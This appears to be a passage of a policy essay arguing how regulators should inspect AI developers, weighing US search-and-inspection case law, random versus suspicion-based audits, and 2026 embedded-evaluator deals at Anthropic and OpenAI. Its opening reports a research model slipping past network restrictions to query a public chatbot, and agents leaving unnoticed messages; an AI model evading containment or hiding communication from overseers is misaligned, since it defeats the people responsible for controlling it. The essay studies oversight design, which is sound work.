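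On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, an event that the designers of the new monitoring had not studied. The monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before it stopped, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A kill switch failure, reported in the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), may explain the delay. Detection was still much faster than in May, when agents left messages for two weeks before anyone is known to have noticed.

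OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, including models that had shown no sign of misbehaving. In this case, the shared setup was a sound reason to include them from the start. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", and any other model behind the same controls might have been able to use that gap. During the pause, OpenAI looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

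In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company now uses from training to release. They include a central halt system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes in more detail. The system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the halt system breaks down. It could have shortened the delay on September 20, but would have made no difference on June 27, when staff decided against stopping the run.

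OpenAI has also proposed a rule that could stop training without an alert or any other sign that something was wrong. On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, the document should be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

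## What changes when no person's liberty is at stake

In September 2026 OpenAI paused models that had shown no sign of misbehaving, but a police officer who detained people without any sign of wrongdoing would break the law. The main objection to borrowing *Terry*'s threshold is that it exists to protect people, and a model is not a person.

### The objection

Warren allowed the frisk in *Terry* only after weighing the need for it against the burden on the person searched, who may be frightened or humiliated and has usually done nothing wrong. The police must state facts that justify a frisk because it imposes that burden.

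A police stop restricts a person's freedom, but an inspector can test an AI model without interrupting its work. The inspector can copy the weights and examine the copy while the original continues to serve customers, resetting the copy after every task to run the same test 10,000 times. The copy is an imperfect substitute because it lacks the live tools and stored user data that may bring out a fault.

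Without that burden, Warren's balancing test has no intrusion to weigh against the need to investigate. He accepted less than probable cause because a frisk intrudes less than an arrest does, and by the same reasoning a step that intrudes on nobody would require no suspicion at all. The cost formula used earlier gives a similar answer. With its invented values, a $500 automated test of a copy would be worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeded 0.01%. The assumed base rate was ten times that, so a regulator should run the test on every model without waiting for a signal.

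The objection that no person's liberty is at stake holds for the model itself, but a regulator also demands documents from a company, enters its buildings and reads what its users have typed. The closest legal comparison is therefore business inspections, for which US law seldom requires suspicion.

### Records on demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, ordered 20 salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices. A court backed the order, and the companies reported that they had complied. A little over four years later, the FTC demanded detailed new reports, including salt prices going back to January 1944. Two producers refused and called the demand a fishing expedition, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950).

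Justice Robert Jackson ruled for the FTC even though he assumed, for the sake of argument, that it had no evidence of a new violation and at most "a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity". He compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" was reason enough to ask. An agency's demand is lawful if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

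The salt producers were already under a court order, which made the FTC's inquiry easier to defend, but Jackson's three conditions do not require past wrongdoing. He also wrote that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, because they receive privileges from the government and have a collective effect on the public.

Under *Morton Salt*, the FTC could, even with no evidence that the claim is false, ask a developer that advertises its chatbot as safe for children to produce the tests behind the claim. Under the inspection steps proposed earlier, an official needs one specific signal before sending written questions. US law does not require that signal, so its purpose is to help a busy regulator decide whom to ask first.

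One of the salt companies warned that an agency with this power could make car manufacturers file automobiles with their reports. Jackson replied that the power did not extend nearly that far. An AI developer could make a similar argument if an agency demanded a model's weights as part of a "report", since the weights are the product. The FTC also had a separate power to examine and copy documents, and a court might have to decide whether weights count as a document.

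### Inspection under a neutral plan

Entering a building is more intrusive than sending a letter. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1967, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant was apparently living on the ground floor, which the building's permit did not allow. The tenant turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city charged him with a crime.

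The Court held that the city needed a warrant but did not need evidence that the particular home violated the housing code. A judge could issue the warrant based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area.

Justice Byron White reached this result with the balancing test that Warren borrowed a year later for *Terry*. White weighed the danger of fires and epidemics against the invasion of privacy. He also considered that many hazards are hidden, such as faulty wiring, which cannot be seen from the street and which the occupant may not know about. He thought the invasion of privacy was limited because the inspections were "neither personal in nature nor aimed at the discovery of evidence of crime". Under the same test, a frisk required suspicion but a home inspection did not. If a home can be inspected without suspicion, a suspicion requirement for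 software is hard to defend on grounds of liberty.

A fault in a model is much like faulty wiring, because users cannot see it and the developer may not know it is there. In Camara v. Municipal Court, Justice White also reasoned that housing inspections are not aimed at finding evidence of crime, but this point fits AI less well. He conceded that cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts, and an AI inspection can also end in a large fine. An inspection becomes more like a police search the more it aims at punishment.

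Even Justice Douglas, who insisted on probable cause in *Terry*, treated routine inspections differently. In an earlier dissent that *Camara* quotes, he wrote that the time since the last inspection might be enough to justify a warrant. His objection to *Terry* therefore gives little support for requiring suspicion before scheduled audits.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to businesses. A federal workplace safety inspector came to a company as part of a general schedule, not because of a complaint, and the owner refused to let him in without a warrant. The Court sided with the owner because inspections without warrants give officials "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. But the Court said a warrant could rest on a general plan drawn from neutral sources, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often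 the agency wants to visit.

An AI regulator could publish a plan to inspect every model with more than ten million users once a year. Under *Barlow's*, it could then obtain a warrant to enter a developer's offices by showing that the developer's model met that description, but it could not obtain one if an official had simply chosen the developer.

Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues dissented. They thought Congress could authorise routine inspections without warrants, and that a warrant issued without evidence of a violation departed from the text of the Fourth Amendment. Such a warrant protects a company less than an ordinary one, but it still makes it harder for an official to target a company out of spite, because the official must describe the inspection programme and explain why the company falls within it. In *Barlow's*, the government had done neither. It had told the lower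 court only that the visit was part of an inspection programme.

Suspicion still had a role in workplace safety law, even though the agency could already inspect on a schedule. Employees could report a hazard in writing, and if the agency found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the hazard existed, it had to carry out a special inspection as soon as practicable. The employees' evidence therefore made an inspection mandatory and gave it priority. A suspicion threshold for AI audits could do the same, even if regulators needed no suspicion for routine checks.

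### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

Inspectors may enter some businesses without any warrant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger*, decided in 1987, the Court upheld such inspections of junkyards that dismantle cars. It reasoned that owners in a "closely regulated" industry expect less privacy. It set three conditions:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
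- Inspections without warrants must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute must do the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections, defining their scope and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

In *New York v. Burger*, the Supreme Court treated junkyards as a closely regulated industry because their owners had to register with the state, pay a fee and keep a record of vehicles and parts for the police to examine. The United States has no comparable general licence for AI developers. California's SB 53 imposes a few reporting duties on the largest developers, but these are much less extensive than New York's rules for junkyards.

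The novelty of AI would not by itself rule out warrantless inspections. *Burger* quotes an earlier ruling that it would be absurd to exempt new industries, such as nuclear power, just because their regulation is recent. A government lawyer could argue that advanced AI also poses enormous safety risks. But the test depends mainly on how thoroughly the law already regulates an industry, so danger alone does not meet it.

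The Court has since read the exception narrowly. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that let police see hotels' guest registers on demand. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reports that the justices struck it down by five votes to four. According to the digital rights group EFF, the majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reports that the majority said hotels differ from these businesses because hotels do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

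AI developers would find it harder than hotels to argue that their business is harmless, but they would probably not count as closely regulated today. Congress could change that by requiring licences and regular inspections. It would still have to show that requiring warrants would defeat the purpose of the inspections. The Court accepted that requiring warrants for mine inspections might alert owners and let them hide hazards. An AI developer with similar warning could delete logs or swap one model for another. However, if the law required developers to register a digital fingerprint of each released model, an inspector could later detect a swap, which would weaken the case for surprise inspections.

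*Patel* lets a business have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before the business faces a penalty for refusing. An AI developer that received a demand for its chat logs could ask a judge to narrow it. The judge would not have to find that the model was suspicious. The procedure would not have to delay urgent cases either, because *Camara* preserved the government's traditional power to act without a warrant in emergencies, for example to seize spoiled food.

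### The interests that remain

In the company cases, other safeguards take the place of suspicion. Those safeguards may be enough for AI as well, depending on what an inspection can harm. The table gives a judgement for each of five interests, and the reasons follow.

| Interest | When it calls for suspicion | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Before anyone reads them | Narrow searches; removal of names |
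| Trade secrets | Not by itself | Confidentiality duties; limits on inspectors' later jobs |
| Security of the weights | Not by itself | Access on the developer's own servers |
| Uninterrupted service | Before a suspension | Tests on a copy |
| Freedom from retaliation | Whenever officials choose the target | Written reasons; early review by a judge |

### Users' private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. An inspector who reads those conversations intrudes on a person, even though the suspicion is about the model. White's description of housing inspections as impersonal does not fit such a search. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted in *Barlow's* that defining the scope of a search matters more when it includes documents.

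Users usually won't know that an inspector has read their conversations, so they cannot object. The developer can object for them, but it may care more about hiding a fault, or about pleasing the regulator, than about its users' privacy.

A threshold protects users best when the search is also limited. Suppose each conversation an inspector reads does $1 of harm to someone's privacy, count only that harm, and keep the earlier values for the loss and the chance of finding the fault. Reading a million conversations would then require a 20% probability of a fault. Reading 20,000 from the relevant product and dates would require 0.4%, or 0.8% if the narrower search were half as likely to find the fault. The single alert in the earlier example, which gave a probability of 8%, would justify the narrow search but not the wide one.

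Removing names would reduce the harm further, though people often reveal who they are in what they write. A program that counts how often a model switches off a log, without showing anyone the text, intrudes much less, so auditors could run it with weaker evidence or none. They should need reasonable suspicion before a person reads the text.

### Trade secrets, weights and interrupted service

If an inspector leaks a trade secret to a competitor, the developer suffers the same harm whether the inspector had strong evidence or none. A suspicion threshold would reduce the number of inspections, but it would not make each one less likely to leak secrets. Confidentiality duties address that risk directly, especially with penalties for leaks and a waiting period before an inspector may work for a competitor.

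Developers can fairly reply that few people have the skills to inspect an advanced model, and that many of them will eventually work for a competitor. That is a reason to show each inspector only what the question requires, but not to refuse inspection, because under *Morton Salt* companies have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret". Jackson also expected a company to ask the agency for reasonable conditions before going to court, and a developer could propose confidentiality terms at that point.

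Theft of the weights is irreversible and could be far more damaging than a leaked document. Suppose giving an inspector a copy creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a theft that would cost $10 billion. The expected cost is $10 million, as much as finding the fault would save in the earlier example, so even near-certainty that the model was faulty could not justify the risk.

Now suppose the inspector works on the developer's servers, which reduces the chance of theft to 1 in 100,000. The average cost falls to $100,000, and a 2% probability of a fault is enough to justify the inspection. These figures are invented, but they show why secure access has to come first. A regulator that demanded stronger evidence but stored the weights carelessly would still expose them to theft whenever it carried out an inspection.

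Inspectors can mostly avoid interrupting a model's use by testing a copy. Federal rules at the time of *Barlow's* already required workplace inspectors to avoid "unreasonable disruption" of a business. Suspending a model, however, can leave a clinic or a small firm without a tool that its staff rely on. That harm to outsiders is a reason to require probable cause for a suspension, as proposed earlier, but not for the tests that precede it.

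### Investigations that punish speech

An official can use an inspection to punish a company for what it has said. In November 2023 the non-profit watchdog Media Matters reported that the social network X had placed corporate advertisements next to antisemitic posts and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri soon demanded Media Matters' records, and federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation.

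The FTC sent its own demand in May 2025. The 16-page document covered 20 categories of information, including editorial methods, budgets and communications with other groups. The FTC left out the legally required explanation of the suspected violation. A district judge blocked the demand in August.

In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to lift that block while the FTC appealed. The judges presume that an agency acts in good faith, but the FTC's chairman had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and had hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters. These undisputed facts, together with the breadth of the unexplained demand, supported a preliminary finding of retaliation.

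A company normally can't challenge an FTC demand in court until the agency sues to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the demand was already doing harm. Other groups had stopped working with Media Matters, and its staff had held back from reporting on the agency. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles".

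The appeal never reached a final ruling. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026 and told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters (2026) instead says that the FTC withdrew because it expected to lose, and that the agency agreed never to send Media Matters a similar demand again.

That same month, the Supreme Court strengthened the position of such organisations in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded information about the donors of a pregnancy centre that opposes abortion. The justices held unanimously that the demand injured the centre as soon as the state issued it, because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026). The centre could therefore sue in federal court before any court had ordered it to comply.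 The justices did not decide whether the demand was lawful.

The law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients of investigative demands, especially demands that burden speech or association. An AI developer that received a sweeping demand after criticising a government policy could try to use the ruling. But the developer would have to show harm to its speech or associations, and legal bills or lost customers might not qualify. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, notes that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand and almost never block one in advance.

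Because courts step in so rarely, the audit rule itself has to make retaliation difficult. A suspicion threshold helps by forcing an official to state what the company may have done wrong, which the FTC failed to do. The stated reason could still be a pretext, so officials should also have to explain, as proposed earlier, why they are not inspecting other models with the same fault. A neutral plan helps by taking the choice of company away from the official. The risk of retaliation is greatest when an official can pick a target without suspicion or a neutral plan, as *Morton Salt* allows for requests for records. An AI regulator should give up that freedom for any demand that goes much beyond a few written questions.

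The hardest case is one in which a model is dangerous and officials really are retaliating against its developer. The public lost little protection against immediate danger when the courts blocked the FTC's demand, but blocking an inspection of a faulty medical chatbot could leave patients at risk. A judge who found signs of retaliation could instead transfer the inspection to officials who had no part in the original decision, and limit it to the fault for which there is evidence.

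## Inspection that needs no suspicion

Suspicionless inspection means inspecting on a schedule, at random, or through inspectors who are always present, without needing evidence against the company. It makes retaliation harder, discourages developers from cutting corners, finds faults that produce no warning sign, and shows how common faults are.

### What suspicion-based inspections leave out

An inspector who examines only suspected models never learns how many faults the warning signs miss. In the earlier example of 100,000 models, 100 had a serious fault, and a monitor flagged 90 of them along with 999 sound models. Suppose instead that 900 models had the fault and the monitor flagged only a tenth of them. An inspector who examined every flagged model would see almost the same results in both cases.

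| | Few faults, good monitor | Many faults, poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 100 | 900 |
| Faulty models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Sound models flagged | 999 | 991 |
| Hit rate among flagged models | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Faulty models nobody inspects | 10 | 810 |

Inspecting 500 randomly chosen models that had no alert would probably show which situation was real. If 810 of all the models without an alert were faulty, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 were faulty, the chance would be 5%.

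Some weaknesses are invisible from outside a company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a review that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published in October 2026. Anthropic had commissioned METR to check part of its August risk report. The report's unpublished version included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR concluded that some risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested.

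Regular inspection also changes what developers do beforehand. Suppose a developer can save $1 million by skipping a safety test but would pay a $20 million fine if an inspector found out. Skipping the test stops being profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. The regulator sets the chance of an inspection in a lottery, but under a suspicion rule the developer partly controls it, because a company that keeps fewer logs gives inspectors fewer grounds for suspicion.

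### Sobriety checkpoints

In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that an officer needs suspicion to pull over a single car for a licence check, because otherwise the officer would have unlimited discretion over whom to stop. The Court suggested that a roadblock for all oncoming traffic might not require suspicion.

The US Supreme Court approved a sobriety checkpoint in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990). Police had stopped all 126 vehicles that arrived over 75 minutes, delaying each for about 25 seconds on average. They arrested two of the drivers (1.6%) for drunk driving. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the danger of drunk driving outweighed such a slight intrusion. It added that officers might need individualized suspicion to hold a driver for a longer sobriety test.

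Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that checkpoints did little for road safety and that ordinary patrols could have caught more drunk drivers. His point about arrests is fair, but checkpoints can also discourage people from driving drunk. Later reviews have generally found that well-publicised checkpoints reduce alcohol-related crashes.

In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down drug checkpoints. Indianapolis police had stopped 1,161 vehicles and made arrests in about 9% of the stops, more than five times the rate in *Sitz*. The Court objected because the checkpoints were meant to detect ordinary crime rather than address a specific danger on the road.

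Under the cases on administrative searches, regulators have more freedom with businesses than police have with drivers, but the limit in *Edmond* is still useful for AI. A routine programme resembles a sobriety checkpoint if it checks whether developers' monitoring works, and the Indianapolis checkpoints if it searches their files for any offence.

### Resident examiners and drug factories

Government examiners work inside the largest US banks, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. Being on site lets them see how a company behaves between formal reviews, but they may also grow close to the people they watch, so the nuclear regulator moves its inspectors to other plants after several years. Their presence also doesn't guarantee that they will act. Examiners were working inside the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent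 it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes routine surveillance inspections of drug factories without evidence of a problem, and for-cause inspections when it has reason to believe that a factory has serious quality problems. Since 2012, US law has required the FDA to schedule routine inspections according to risk. The risk factors include a factory's past violations, its recalls, the dangers of the drugs it makes and whether anyone has inspected it in the last four years. Evidence too weak to justify a for-cause inspection can therefore still lead the FDA to make a routine one sooner.

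### Suspicion-based powers that go unused

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member country demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice if it suspects another member of a violation. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. In the convention's first 25 years, no country demanded one, while inspectors made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants.

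The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can call for a "special inspection" when routine inspections and a country's declarations don't give it enough information. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request. In 1993 it demanded one in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency did not demand another in the following 30 years.

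This is probably because a suspicion-based inspection amounts to a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. An AI regulator that relies on developers' cooperation could hesitate for similar reasons. The European Union's scientific panel, for example, has issued no publicly known alerts, though it is still new. Officials can make a routine visit without accusing anyone, which avoids a diplomatic or political fight.

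Routine inspections have a different weakness, which is that they can miss undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the country ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex. An inspector who examines only the models on a developer's list could likewise overlook one that the company uses internally. Tips and other warning signs are most valuable for finding this kind of undeclared activity.

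### Evaluators inside Anthropic

AI companies began their own version of resident inspection in autumn 2026. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

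Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to 春夏冬, this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, although Anthropic may share design details if they matter to a risk assessment.

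METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly how much access it received and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less independence. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company chooses what information to provide, and evaluators need its approval to publish.

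METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much these redactions can matter. METR disclosed that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing details could help competitors speed up their own research, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

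Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank examiners because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR's staff are too few and too close socially to people at AI companies. The point about authority is stronger, because bank examiners have legal power, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR if a finding is inconvenient. Voluntary testing has already shown this limit. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

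Evaluators also become dependent on a company when it pays them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors whose access is narrower. Two of them describe their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

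| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and correct training | Will publish some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
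| METR | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the work. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so people outside management will see what is withheld from the public.

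Informal conversation with employees is the hardest part of an inspection to arrange. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

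These restrictions matter because an embedded assessor is useful mainly for the chance to notice something nobody thought to look for. In June, OpenAI's staff had the evidence about their misbehaving agents but did not connect it. An assessor limited to a fixed list of models and approved contacts might not have connected it either.

METR has also tried inspecting companies on a schedule. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month, using their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models. A shared timetable lets evaluators compare companies, and no company can avoid scrutiny by keeping a model for internal use.

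### Auditors required by the accord and by law

AI companies made a broader promise in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

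What an auditor can see and publish depends on its agreement with the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Mowshowitz, who finds the claim plausible, OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the claim is correct, a company can keep its pledge under an agreement with quite narrow terms.

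A law could set the terms of inspections that need no suspicion. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and show the state's attorney general the full version on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed the following year, does not require outside audits.

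New York City has required narrower annual audits since 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias and publish a summary. The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the rule. Its officials reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that auditors had found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When a law requires companies to commission audits, someone therefore needs to check that they comply, even if no one complains.

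### How many random inspections are enough

If a share f of all cases has a fault, the chance that n random inspections include at least one faulty case is 1 − (1 − f)^n. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this formula to plan audits of people instead of models. An auditor would question a team for perhaps 90 minutes about research that AI helped to produce. If nobody on the team understood an important part of the research, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

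If teams would fail 25% of such audits, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. That would be a modest workload for one quarter. The table shows this calculation for the three failure rates that Bodkin and colleagues consider and for rarer faults.

| Share of cases with the fault | Random inspections for a 99% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 10% | 44 |
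| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests, which found six bad runs among 141,006, shows what happens with a much rarer fault. If an inspector draws n of the N runs at random, each bad run has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all six stay out is about (1 − n/N)^6. Setting this to 1% gives:

(1 − n/N)^6 = 0.01, so n/N = 1 − 0.01^(1/6) ≈ 0.536

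For a 99% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, the inspector would need to sample about 75,600 runs, more than half of the total. A 1% sample would have only a 6% chance of including any. For a 99% chance of including all six, the inspector would need about 140,800 runs, so it would be simpler to search every run.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the inspector recognises every bad run they examine. To catch hidden faults, inspectors would need a larger sample or more thorough inspections.

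### When to use lots and when to use signals

Random inspection works well for faults that are common or easy to check for. Poor record-keeping, monitors that miss obvious attacks and staff who don't understand their own systems may all be common enough for a few dozen inspections to reveal. Inspectors can also find rare faults if a program can search every record with little effort.

Choosing models by lot works badly when faults are rare and each inspection is expensive. If 1 in 1,000 models is faulty, an inspector would have to examine 4,603 for a 99% chance of including at least one faulty model. At $50,000 each, those inspections would cost $230 million. Inspecting the 1,089 models that the monitor flagged in the earlier example would cost about $54 million and cover 90 of the 100 faulty ones. Bodkin and colleagues also use risk cues when failures are less common.

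The best interval between inspections depends on what the inspector is examining. Gomez and colleagues judge that model test results go out of date fastest, as new models and new attacks appear, while a company's decision-making structures change slowly. A regulator could therefore test models several times a year but review each company's governance annually.

### A random minimum, with suspicion deciding where to go deeper

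A regulator can split one budget between the two designs. Suppose it can afford 100 substantial inspections a year and assigns 20 at random and the other 80 based on evidence. In one year, the 20 random inspections have a 99% chance of including at least one case of a given fault that affects 21% of models. Over five years, the 100 random inspections would have the same chance of including a fault that affects 4.5% of models, if its frequency stayed constant.

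The random inspections would also test whether the regulator's triggers for suspicion help it find faulty models. If inspectors found faults in 40% of suspected models and 4% of randomly chosen ones, the triggers would be helping. If the two rates were the same, the regulator would be wasting effort on its triggers and should change them.

Inspectors must not be able to skip a randomly selected audit because it looks dull or awkward. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors decide against a targeted audit if they write down why, but require them to carry out every audit that the lottery selects. A regulator should also publish in advance what share of audits will be random, since officials under pressure to show results would be tempted to shrink it.

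Every developer could face the same light check, as every driver at the checkpoint in *Sitz* faced a short stop. An inspector who noticed something specific would have grounds to investigate further. But if every random inspection stayed light, the regulator would learn only how common easily visible faults are. The regulator should therefore conduct a full technical examination of a few randomly chosen models, though random selection alone should not let inspectors read users' private conversations.
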